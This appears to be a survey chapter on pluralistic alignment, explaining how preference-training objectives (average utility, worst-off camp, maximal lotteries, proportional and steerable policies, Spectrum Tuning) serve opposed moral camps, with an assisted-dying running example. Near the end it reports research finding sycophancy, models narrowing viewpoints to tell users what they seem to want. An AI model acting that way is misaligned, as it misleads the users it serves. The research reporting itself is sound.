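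To measure viewpoints more directly, Karouzos and colleagues used a judge model to assess whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. On PRISM, contradictions still outweighed agreement among the reasoning model's answers, but no longer did among the other model's. This suggests that the other model lost opposing positions as well as variety. They caution that the remaining contradictions could be incoherence instead of real differences in stance, and that their measures can't show which perspectives disappeared.

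In a controlled experiment, Dierking and colleagues measured viewpoints directly, using questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side and tested them on new questions. Models trained by imitation chose the favoured side on nearly all the new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The shift extended to topics absent from training and to answers in the models' own words. It also appeared with reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation.

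The models also became worse at expressing the other side when told to. At first they could take either side when asked, but by the end of training the Llama model could almost never take the opposing side on multiple-choice questions. It usually couldn't even identify which answer matched the opposing view. In reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, a weaker KL penalty made this loss worse. The ability lasted longer in free-form answers, where some models could still argue for a position they no longer selected in multiple choice, but it declined there too with further training.

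The loss was largely reversible. After a little extra training in matching answers to views, the Llama model again recognised and followed both sides on over 90% of new questions, while mostly keeping its trained default. The model had apparently retained the opposing view, even though ordinary prompts and direct instructions no longer brought it out.

These experiments used deliberately one-sided training, so they don't show how far deployed models have narrowed on moral questions. In the main runs, every preference label favoured the same side, as if no rater disagreed. But a developer who trains on majority labels would get the same kind of data from a 60% majority that prefers the same side on every question.

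## Choosing one policy for several camps

Even after a developer has found the two camps and can train a policy that does not collapse, they still have to decide how often the policy should give each answer, because one model will serve people who want opposite answers.

### The limit on a policy that does not know its user

A policy that sees only the prompt gives every user the same mix of answers. Let $S_k$ be the set of responses that camp $k$ likes best. If no response belongs to two of these sets, then

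$$\sum_k \pi(S_k)\le 1,$$

because the probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another cannot add up to more than one. With two camps, giving one its best response 60% of the time leaves at most 40% for the other. With $K$ camps, at least one gets its best response no more than $1/K$ of the time. Better data or training cannot change this.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two equally common types of user. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mix of the responses has an average utility of ½, while a policy that conditions on the user's type achieves 1. In the assisted-dying example, a policy that conditioned on the user's camp would also achieve 1. Without that information, the highest possible average is 0.8 in version one, from always giving the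 compromise (C), and 0.6 in version two, from always giving the firm yes (A).

A policy can therefore always give every camp its best response only if the camps share a best response or the policy knows something about the user. This limit doesn't apply to responses that are merely good. In version one, for example, C gives everybody 0.8.

When neither condition holds, the developer needs an objective that trades the camps off against each other. The table compares four such objectives, leaving out the KL penalty. In the table, $w_k$ is camp $k$'s share of raters, and $U_k(\pi)$ is the camp's utility under policy $\pi$, the average value its members put on the policy's answers. $M(y,z)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$.

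| Objective | Formula | Information needed | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | maximise $\sum_k w_kU_k(\pi)$ | Strengths of preference on a common scale | C | A |
| Worst-off camp | maximise $\min_k U_k(\pi)$ | Each camp's utilities, with a common zero and scale | C | A and B, 50% each |
| Maximal lottery | maximise $\min_{\pi'}\sum_{y,z}\pi(y)\pi'(z)M(y,z)$ | Win rates | A | A |
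| Proportionality | $\pi(y)$ = share of raters who rank $y$ first | First choices | A 60%, B 40% | A 60%, B 40% |

### Average utility

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues for ranking responses by average utility, on the grounds that this ranking depends only on what choices can reveal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 1 to the value one camp gives every response doesn't change that camp's choices. It also raises every response's average by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The paper proves that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums have this property. It then weights everyone equally, since any other weights would need a strong justification.

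Even on ordinary opinion data, ranking options by average utility can give a different result from ranking them by Borda score, which standard training follows. The paper uses a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. The option with the highest Borda score was only the second or third choice of each of three political groups, while the option with the highest average utility was "not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans. The utilities are estimates that rely on a model of how people choose, so the result doesn't establish which option would please people more.

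Win rates alone do not determine average utility, as earlier sections explained, so the paper asks what developers could do if they knew more about their raters. A modest step is to collect two comparisons from the same person. If $d$ is the average gap between two responses' values and $V$ is the variance of that gap across raters, the win rate is approximately

$$\sigma(d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(d)\,V.$$

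When the average gap $d$ is positive, the second derivative $\sigma''(d)$ is negative, so disagreement pulls the win rate towards 50%. Standard training therefore underestimates $d$. Developers can use paired answers to estimate the amount of disagreement, $V$, and correct for it, but only approximately.

An exact method exists if representatives of every type of rater judge every pair. Let $d_k$ be type $k$'s gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$. Since $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t)=e^t$,

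$$\frac{P(\text{all types choose }y_1)}{P(\text{all types choose }y_2)}=\prod_k\frac{\sigma(d_k)}{\sigma(-d_k)}=\exp\Big(\sum_k d_k\Big).$$

Among the pairs on which everyone agrees, the odds therefore give the sum of the gaps, and also the average if the types are equally common. A loss that uses only these pairs is consistent, meaning that with enough data it finds the policy with the best average utility. But it discards every comparison on which the types disagree. The paper proves that with more than three types, any consistent loss that fits the policy directly to comparisons must do the same.

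The waste would be severe for opposed camps. If one camp values A ten points above B and the other values B ten points above A, their representatives will agree in only about one comparison in 11,000. The paper's language-model experiment avoided this problem by simulating three types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length texts, and redrawing their choices until all three agreed. Reward models trained on the agreed choices matched the true average preference in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. For directly trained policies, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. These gains do not account for the number of answers the method discarded.

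Developers can use all the data by fitting a reward function for each type, averaging the functions, and relabeling the comparisons with the average before training the policy. This takes more training and storage, and it works only if developers can identify the types.

Average utility also requires a common scale for strength of preference. When developers infer strength from hesitation, a camp that answers more consistently gets larger fitted values, whether its members care more or are just more certain. Like the weights in Harsanyi's theorem, these larger values could change the best answer in version two from A to B. The paper acknowledges that the choice of objective is a social and political question, and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

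### The worst-off camp

In version two, the policy with the best average utility always answers with a firm yes, which leaves 40% of people with nothing they value. Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF uses a separate reward for each camp and instead maximises the utility of the worst-off camp, an idea from egalitarian social choice theory. At each training step, it finds the camp with the lowest score under the current policy and updates the policy to increase that camp's reward, with a KL penalty.

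The results in the table follow from adding the two camps' utilities. In version one, the sum is 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.6 for C. No policy can exceed a sum of 1.6, so the worse-off camp can get at most 0.8, which is what C gives both camps. In version two, the sum for C is only 0.4. No policy can exceed a sum of 1, so the worse-off camp can get at most 0.5, and only an even split between A and B achieves this. Average utility under that split is 0.5, below the 0.6 from always giving A.

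Chakraborty and colleagues support their proposal with what they call an impossibility theorem for training on a single reward. They compare the best policy for a group with the policy trained on one reward fitted to everybody, scoring both by the group's own reward with the KL penalty included. The group's alignment gap is how far the second policy falls short of the first. The theorem gives a lower bound on this gap, which is higher for groups that have more distinctive preferences or make up a smaller share of raters.

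The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because any single policy leaves such a gap when groups want different things. In version two, the even split leaves each camp half a unit short of what its own policy would provide. A single reward can lead to a policy as close to the even split as one likes. This follows from the formula for the optimal policy in the previous section, which implies that any policy that gives each response some probability is optimal for some reward, provided that the base model can produce every response. But fitting one reward to pooled comparisons doesn't produce such a reward.

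The first experiment used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of raters preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. The two preferences were compatible, so one review could satisfy both groups.

A larger experiment trained Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4 to simulate the raters and judge the results. The table shows how often each group in three pairs preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. The ratios are the groups' relative sizes in the data used for the single reward.

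| Training method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% and 60.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |
| One reward, 1:1 | 56.0% and 52.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% |
| One reward, 10:1 | 55.1% and 45.1% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did much better for the second group than a single reward trained on data with a ten-to-one majority. But its reward functions came from groups of equal size, so the 1:1 row is the closer comparison, and the gains there range from about 1 to 8 percentage points. With only 50 test prompts, most of these differences could be due to chance. The groups' preferences also overlapped a lot. If two groups disagreed about every pair of answers, their percentages would add up to 100, but under MaxMin-RLHF they add up to 110 to 118. The experiment therefore shows that the method can produce improvements that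 both groups like, which is easier than dividing answers between opposed moral camps.

A common objection is that the worst-off objective can give a tiny camp great weight. The camps' shares don't appear in the formula, so in version two the policy would still answer with B half the time if only 1% of raters wanted it. If a third camp valued only a fourth response, the policy would give each camp's favourite a third of the time. The number of camps a developer chooses to fit could therefore matter more than the camps' sizes.

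The worst-off objective also requires more information than choices contain. If we add 1 to all of camp 2's values in version two, its choices stay the same. But it now values even its least favourite response at 1, so it is never worse off than camp 1, and the objective switches from an even split to always giving A. Developers therefore need a reason to treat the zero on one camp's scale as equal to the zero on the other's. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* rejects this objective for that reason.

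### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A developer without a common scale can work with win rates alone. A maximal lottery, the mix of responses that no other mix beats on average, can resolve a Condorcet cycle by spreading probability over the responses in it, but it does not spread probability across the answers of two opposed camps. In the assisted-dying example, A beats every other response by a margin of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A policy that gives some other answer with probability $q$ loses to "always A" by an average margin of $0.2q$, so the maximal lottery has $q=0$ and always gives A.

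The same is true if camp 1 has 51% of raters. If the camps are exactly equal, every margin is zero and every policy is a maximal lottery, so a change of one percentage point can take the rule from allowing every policy to allowing only one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, which recommends the rule for language models, says it returns a distribution over the options "when there is debate". That is true when majority preferences form a cycle, but a 60 to 40 public split over assisted dying is also a debate, and there the rule returns one answer. Maximal lotteries also ignore how strongly people feel, so the result is the same in both versions.

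The paper proves that Nash learning from human feedback, a training method introduced in 2023, approximates maximal lotteries. Developers replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a rater is to prefer the first. They then train the policy as a player in a game, where the payoff is the chance that its response beats the opponent's. With the usual penalty, the policy $\pi$ maximises and its opponent $\pi'$ minimises

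$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. According to *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the equilibrium is unique and both players use the same policy, provided that the players can produce the same responses as the base model. In practice, the policy usually plays against versions of itself. Some algorithms guarantee only that the average of all the policies visited during training approaches the equilibrium. Cai and colleagues describe newer algorithms whose final policy also approaches it, which matters because developers normally release the final policy.

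A KL penalty makes the result less extreme. At the equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi)/\beta\big).$$

If the base model gives A, C and B equally often and β is 0.1, Nash learning gives A 58% of the time, C 25% and B 17%. Ordinary training at the same β gave 93%, 6% and 0.4%. Win rates in this example differ by less than the fitted rewards do, so the same penalty keeps the policy closer to the base model. At β = 0.01, Nash learning gives A more than 99.9% of the time.

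### Distortion

A developer who wants high average utility but has only anonymous comparisons can't be sure of finding the best policy. How far short might a method fall? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answer this with a measure from voting theory. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio

$$\frac{\text{best attainable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the policy the method produces}},$$

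taken over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that the method might achieve only a quarter of what was possible.

They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma\big(s(u(y)-u(z))\big)$, where $s$ measures how sharply choices follow utilities. (This is β in the paper, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) At $s=1$ this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At $s=10$, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.995% of the time.

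Nash learning's distortion is at most

$$D(s)=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

which is about 1.08 for $s=1$, 2.5 for $s=5$ and 5 for $s=10$. For large $s$ it is close to $s/2$.

The proof encloses the logistic curve between two straight lines. For utility gaps from 0 to 1, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope $s/4$, and above the line joining its endpoints, which has slope $\ell=\sigma(s)-\tfrac12$. It follows that, for any two utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

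$$\sigma\big(s(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{s}{4}\,u-\ell\,v.$$

The right side is linear, so averaging it over people gives average utilities. A policy at the Nash equilibrium wins at least half the time against any other policy, including the one with the best average utility, so the left side is at least zero when averaged over both policies' responses. This means $s/4$ times the Nash policy's average utility is at least $\ell$ times the best policy's. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $s/(4\ell)=D(s)$ times the Nash policy's.

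No other method can guarantee less distortion if each person supplies one comparison. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which every comparison splits evenly. Take $s=10$, and suppose 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. People in the first group have strong preferences and nearly always choose the special response. Those in the second have weak preferences and choose against it only slightly more than half the time, so it wins 50% of its comparisons. But its average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other response. The comparisons don't show which response is special, so any method will probably miss it on a long list.

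Standard training with no KL penalty puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. For large $s$, its worst-case distortion is provably between about $s$ and $s^2/4$. Its worst-case distortion is therefore at least twice that of Nash learning.

A KL limit can make standard training much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three responses, S, P and Q. Almost everyone loves S, slightly likes P and gets nothing from Q, while a tiny minority values only Q. Nearly all comparisons involve S, but the base model almost never produces it, so the KL limit leaves only P and Q to choose between. Suppose $s$ is 10, the majority values P at 0.1, and the minority is two people in 10,000. Q then beats S slightly more often than P does, because the minority almost always picks Q over S, while the majority very rarely picks P over S. Q gets the higher reward, and training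 moves the policy to Q even though P's average utility is 500 times as high.

In cases of this kind the distortion grows exponentially with $s$, and it is unbounded if the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently. Nash learning keeps its bound $D(s)$ for any base model and any KL limit. The exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the base model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard training can do when the two match, which is closer to common practice.

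In the assisted-dying example, raters' hesitation can help Nash learning give the response with the best average. In version one, that response is C. If $s$ is below about 8, members of camp 1 choose C over A often enough for C to win the majority contest, so Nash learning gives C. In version two it gives A, which has the best average there. Above about 8, it gives A in both versions, as it does when raters never hesitate. But hesitation may be rare on moral questions, and the guarantee is weakest when raters hesitate least. The guarantee also concerns only the average, so a policy can meet it perfectly and still give camp 2 nothing.

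### Proportional answers

A proportional policy would give each camp's favourite answer in proportion to the camp's share of the population. A random dictatorship does this exactly, but it requires knowing each rater's first choice. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examine how close a method can get to proportionality using only win rates.

Anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to every other response. The share of people who rank $y$ first therefore can't exceed $y$'s lowest win rate, which we can call $m(y)$. In the example, $m$ is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to this upper limit:

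$$\pi(y)=\frac{m(y)}{\sum_z m(z)}.$$

The limits add up to 1.4, so the policy gives A 43% of the time and B and C 29% each. This differs noticeably from the intended 60/40 split, and the policy sometimes gives a compromise that no rater ranks first.

The method guarantees that each response's probability is at least $1/\sum_z m(z)$ times the share of people who rank it first. In the example this fraction is 1/1.4, or 71%, and both camps get exactly that fraction of their share. No method that uses only these win rates can guarantee a larger fraction. The section on ensembles showed that the same win rates can come from a population in which 20% of people rank A first, 40% B and 40% C. To give every group at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its share in both this population and the example's, a policy must give A a probability of at least $0.6\alpha$, and B and C at least $0.4\alpha$ each. These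 add up to $1.4\alpha$, so $\alpha$ can't exceed 1/1.4.

Kim and colleagues prove that with $m$ responses, no method based on win rates can guarantee every population more than $2/m$ of proportionality. This general guarantee is weak for long lists, at most 2% for 100 responses. The split is exactly proportional when only two responses are in contention and everyone prefers some other response to each of the rest. If raters compared only A and B, the policy would split 60/40 between them.

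The method also satisfies three conditions. Moving a response up in people's rankings never lowers its probability, and a response that everyone prefers to another gets at least as much probability. Third, a group with share $w$ can never raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting its preferences. If camp 2 pretended to rank C last, C's lowest win rate would fall to zero and the policy would become 60% A and 40% B. B would gain 11 percentage points, but the lie would benefit camp 2 only in version two, where C is worth little to them.

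Proportionality and majority rule are incompatible here. A wins every majority contest, so a rule that always picks such a winner must give A every time, whereas any degree of proportionality requires giving B some of the time. Kim and colleagues added a setting that moves the policy gradually between the two and tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard training and Nash learning chose films that beat a random film 78% and 77% of the time, respectively, but some groups never got their favourite. The proportional policy won only 60% of the time, but every group got its favourite at least 49% as often as its share warranted.

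Results for language models were less clear. On questions about favourite colours, the least-served group got 9% of its due, compared with almost nothing under direct preference optimisation. When two simulated groups wanted answers at different levels of expertise, the least-served group got 14%, compared with 13% under direct preference optimisation. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to judge which group each answer suited, and they say its errors may have hidden some of the effect.

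Even an exactly proportional policy gives some people an answer they reject, and in the example it does so more often than majority rule. Under the 60/40 split, 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of answers go to someone who ranks them last, compared with 40% if the model always gives A. A later section covers whether a model should answer moral questions by lottery at all.

Proportionality also misses good compromises. In version one, the 60/40 split is worth 0.6 to camp 1 and 0.4 to camp 2, while C is worth 0.8 to both, so both camps would be better off if the model always gave C. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is based only on first choices.

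Another objective handles both versions better. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. (It shares only its namesake, John Nash, with Nash learning.) For the two camps, this means maximising

$$U_1(\pi)^{0.6}\;U_2(\pi)^{0.4}.$$

Under this objective, the best policy always gives C in version one, and in version two it gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. So the policy uses the compromise when it is good and otherwise divides the answers in proportion to camp size. But like the worst-off objective, this one needs each camp's utilities measured from a meaningful zero, which choices can't reveal.

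### Using information about the user

Many chatbots have some information about the person asking, such as saved instructions or earlier conversations. Brodkey and colleagues study a policy that can vary its answers depending on which groups the user belongs to, from a list the developer has named in advance. Training separately on each group is simple if the groups don't overlap. If they do, a user in several groups still receives only one mix of answers, and training a separate policy for each combination could require up to $2^K$ policies for $K$ groups.

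The algorithm learns one policy from a single comparison per user. When a user who belongs to several groups asks a question, it combines the mixes of answers it keeps for those groups. With enough data, the distortion in every group is at most $D(s)$, measured against the best fixed mix for that group. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so covering a small minority takes a much larger dataset. In a group whose members nearly all share a favourite response, distortion approaches 1 as long as the KL limit allows the policy to give that response every time.

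In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. The test measured utility directly from ratings that the researchers had held back, though it involved coffee preferences rather than moral convictions.

The benefit depends on how well the named groups match the camps. Suppose half of all users are in a group where 80% support assisted dying, and the other half are in a group where 40% do. A policy that follows each group's majority gives A to the first group and B to the second. Then 70% of users get their favourite answer, compared with 60% if everyone gets A. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that if the available information is unrelated to people's preferences, no policy can guarantee less distortion than $D(s)$, the same bound as for a policy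 that treats everyone alike.

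## Policies that present, adopt or sample viewpoints

A policy that gives everyone the same mix of answers cannot always give two camps that disagree the answer each prefers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to reflect a range of views, two of which can avoid this limit.

### Three definitions

The definitions depend on the idea of a reasonable answer, which is one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it or that a significant part of the population would agree with. The Overton window of a prompt $x$, written $W(x)$, is the set of all reasonable answers to it. The term comes from political science, where it means the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.

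| Form of pluralism | Definition | Response to the assisted-dying prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The response to $x$ contains or combines every answer in $W(x)$ | One answer that sets out the case for A (the firm yes) and the case for B (the firm no) |
| Steerable | Given $x$ and a viewpoint $a$, the response is consistent with $a$ or follows from it | A for users who ask for a supporter's view, B for users who ask for an opponent's |
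| Distributional | The model gives each answer $y$ as often as a population $G$ does: $P_M(y\mid x)=P_G(y\mid x)$ | A in 60% of conversations and B in 40% |

An Overton answer, here called D, can avoid the limit by presenting both sides in one response. The limit rests on the assumption that no response is a favourite of both camps, and D breaks that assumption if each camp likes it as much as a firm answer on its own side. If both camps value D at only 0.8, it is another compromise, like C in version one, and at 0.2 it is as unwelcome as C in version two. D still differs from C in content, since C takes a qualified position while D reports two positions and takes neither.

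A steerable policy avoids the limit by using information about the user. If all supporters ask for a supporter's answer and all opponents ask for an opponent's, everyone gets the answer they like best. Users who name no viewpoint get a default, and the limit still applies to them.

A distributional policy stays within the limit because its 60% and 40% add up to exactly 100%. The camps' shares appear across many conversations, but each user gets only one sampled response.

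### Whether readers find their own view in an answer

Ordinary training may already push models towards Overton answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that trained models drop irrelevant and unhelpful material and write longer answers, each covering what the original model would have spread across several. A policy that always gives D represents both camps, even though its answer doesn't vary across conversations.

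*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers felt represented by language models' answers. It surveyed 1,208 people, matched to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about politics and the rest covered subjects such as religion, family and work. Each participant took three questions. For each, they wrote a short statement of their own view, rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 on how well each represented their perspective, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

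The researchers grouped participants who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint $y$ if the group's average rating, $\bar r_y$, is at least 4:

$$\text{Coverage}(M,x)=\frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y\in W(x)}\mathbf 1\{\bar r_y\ge 4\}.$$

A model's Overton score is its average coverage over all questions. Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores averaged 0.39 out of a possible 1. DeepSeek V3 had the highest score, 0.417, and Gemma 3-27B the lowest, 0.350.

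These scores probably exaggerate the shortfall. About 60 people answered each question, and the grouping method could form a group from a single person. A question about gay conversion produced 13 groups. Three of the models covered two of them, for a coverage of 0.15, but those two groups contained 82% of the participants. The other eleven groups had about eleven people between them.

A second version of the score weights each group by its size. The models averaged 0.48 on this version, which is harder to explain away because an answer that represented only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.524. Only DeepSeek V3 (0.530) did better than that. On the death penalty, the groups that OpenAI's o4-mini covered made up 46% of participants, the highest share of the eight models, compared with 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

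Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. Blandness is another possible cause, since readers might fairly give a 3 to an even-handed answer that spends half its length arguing against their view. Such an answer could include both camps' views without averaging 4 in either camp. Standard reward fitting could encourage answers like this, given the pull towards compromise that Halpern and colleagues attribute to Borda's rule.

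A model can mention a view much more easily than it can satisfy the people who hold it. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models' explanations of their recommendations on clinical dilemmas scored 0.86 out of 1 for mentioning the values behind both options, yet the recommendations stayed highly consistent. A model can therefore discuss both sides at length and still give nearly everyone the same recommendation.

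The opposite failure is false balance, where a model presents a view with little support as the equal of a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window leads to this. The unweighted score rewards it, because a view with one adherent counts as much as a view with thirty. The weighted score gives a developer less reason to add the minority's case, because with camps of 60% and 40%, an answer that satisfies only the larger camp already gets 0.6. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models could state how much support or certainty each view has, but add that the models of early 2024 struggled to do so.

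Political neutrality is a poor proxy for viewpoint coverage. Across seven models, those that readers in another study judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints. The correlation was only moderate (−0.41) and could easily be due to chance with so few models.

For newer models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how participants would have rated the answers. The newer models showed no clear improvement on the 15 political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, while the older o4-mini scored 0.362. The predictions missed people's real ratings by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 when using the average of the same person's other ratings, so the small gaps in this ranking mean little.

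### Statements that opposed groups can accept

A model can look for one statement that everyone in a group would endorse, instead of listing their views. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a policy question. A language model drafts several group statements, a reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the model revises it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators more often than not.

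The design keeps each person's preferences separate until an explicit voting rule combines them, much as Conitzer and colleagues recommend for training. But a consensus on assisted dying would presumably resemble C. It might include support for patient safeguards but little about legalisation. Both camps would welcome that in version one and find it nearly worthless in version two. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) caution against assuming that broad agreement preserves the full range of disagreement.

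*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) adapts the Overton measure to count what is left out of statements that a language model writes to bridge factions of lawmakers. In an illustration with factions of five, four, two and two members, a statement that satisfies the two largest factions has a coverage of 0.5, although they contain nine of the thirteen members. Longer statements could inflate the measure by addressing more factions.

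### Steering with labels, profiles and past answers

A steerable model needs a description of the viewpoint it should adopt. The simplest description is a label, such as a nationality or a political party. A persona combines several such details into a fictional person, and a value profile summarises in plain language what someone cares about. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, earlier research found that value profiles predict people's ratings better than demographic details do.

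Labels can lead a model to stereotype. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite a study of global opinion surveys by Durmus and others, which found that asking models to represent specific populations can produce harmful stereotypes. A large change in the answers is therefore no proof of accuracy. Wu and Bodhwani propose comparing the model with real people from the group, both before and after steering. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of the model's answers without the label, $P_a$ the distribution with it, and $P_H$ the group's own answers. For some measure of distance $D$, steering has helped if

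$$\Delta=D(P_0,P_H)-D(P_a,P_H)>0.$$

Suppose 80% of a profession supports assisted dying. A model gives the supportive answer 60% of the time by default, and 100% of the time when asked to answer as a member of that profession. If $D$ is the gap between the model's share of supportive answers and the profession's, then $\Delta=0.2-0.2=0$. Naming the profession changed many of the answers without making them more accurate overall, because the model now portrays a divided profession as unanimous.

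Wu and Bodhwani also recommend rewording the label, to check that the effect doesn't depend on one phrase, and including questions on which the groups barely differ. A model that invents differences there is stereotyping. Asking for "the case against assisted dying" instead of a group's opinion avoids part of the problem, because the model doesn't have to guess who holds that position.

A person's past answers are better evidence of their views than a label is. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gave models earlier answers from one person and had them predict the next. With up to 21 earlier answers to the World Values Survey, a large international survey, the models were right 39% to 44% of the time. With one or two earlier answers from a participant in the Habermas Machine study, they correctly predicted the person's position on a new question 19% to 24% of the time,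 compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven options. Prediction may be difficult partly because a person's view on one policy question need not reveal much about their view on another.

Ordinary training for chat makes this kind of steering harder. Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate at adapting to the examples in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. It mostly did as well or better on eight tests of general ability, so it had not simply lost the capacity to use examples. One explanation the researchers offer is that such training leaves models with strong priors that a few examples can't override. Dierking and colleagues similarly found that one-sided training left models unable to take the other side on request.

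A model can also give correct answers while imitating a viewpoint poorly. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examines models that make decisions on behalf of organisations. In one domain, the models were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's values. A model steered towards B might likewise reach the right conclusion for reasons that no opponent of assisted dying would give.

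Users who get only their own side's answer through accurate steering may never see the other side's case. This can happen even when users don't ask for steering. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the claims people make in open discussions, and reports that models cover fewer viewpoints once the user's belief is known. The paper attributes the drop to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Halpern and colleagues, who proposed calibrated ensembles, mention echo chambers as one reason to offer a few broad viewpoints instead of a separate reward for every user.

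### Reproducing the spread of opinion

Spectrum Tuning trains models to match a whole distribution of answers. Sorensen and colleagues collected data from more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys, chat preferences and random draws from known distributions. Each training example is a task description followed by several answers in random order, often all from one person. The model learns to predict each answer from the text before it, and the loss counts only the answers.

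If 60% of people answer A, this loss is lowest on average when the model gives A a probability of 60%. The reward model's loss works the same way for a single pair of responses, but this loss trains the policy itself, so no later reward-maximisation step concentrates the answers on A. The researchers make only one pass through the data, because a model that memorised individual answers would no longer learn the shares.

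The same training also teaches steering, because later answers in an example come from the same person as earlier ones. Suppose a rater's earlier answers show a preference for C over B. In the two-camp population, everyone with that preference also prefers A to B, so the model should raise its estimate that the rater prefers A to B from 60% to 100%. In the population with scattered rankings, it should raise the estimate only to 83%. Linked answers thus show how one person's preferences relate, which anonymous comparisons do not, and the same set of weights can predict the population's shares for a new rater and individual preferences for a rater whose earlier answers are available.

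Sorensen and colleagues tested models from three families on data sources excluded from training. They compared the models' answers with people's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, a model that always answers A has a divergence of 0.16 with natural logarithms or 0.24 with base 2.

| Divergence from people's answers | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
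|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys from many countries | 0.09–0.11 | 0.16–0.27 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Positions in the Habermas Machine study | 0.13–0.16 | 0.24–0.44 | 0.12–0.15 |

Instruction-tuned models were much further from human opinion than the pretrained models they came from. Spectrum Tuning reversed this loss but improved little on the pretrained models. In 21 comparisons with them across seven datasets, it was better in 10, equal in 10 and worse in 1. The two were almost equal on the policy positions, the data closest to moral disagreement. Spectrum Tuning made models easier to use, since they put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about 50% for pretrained models.

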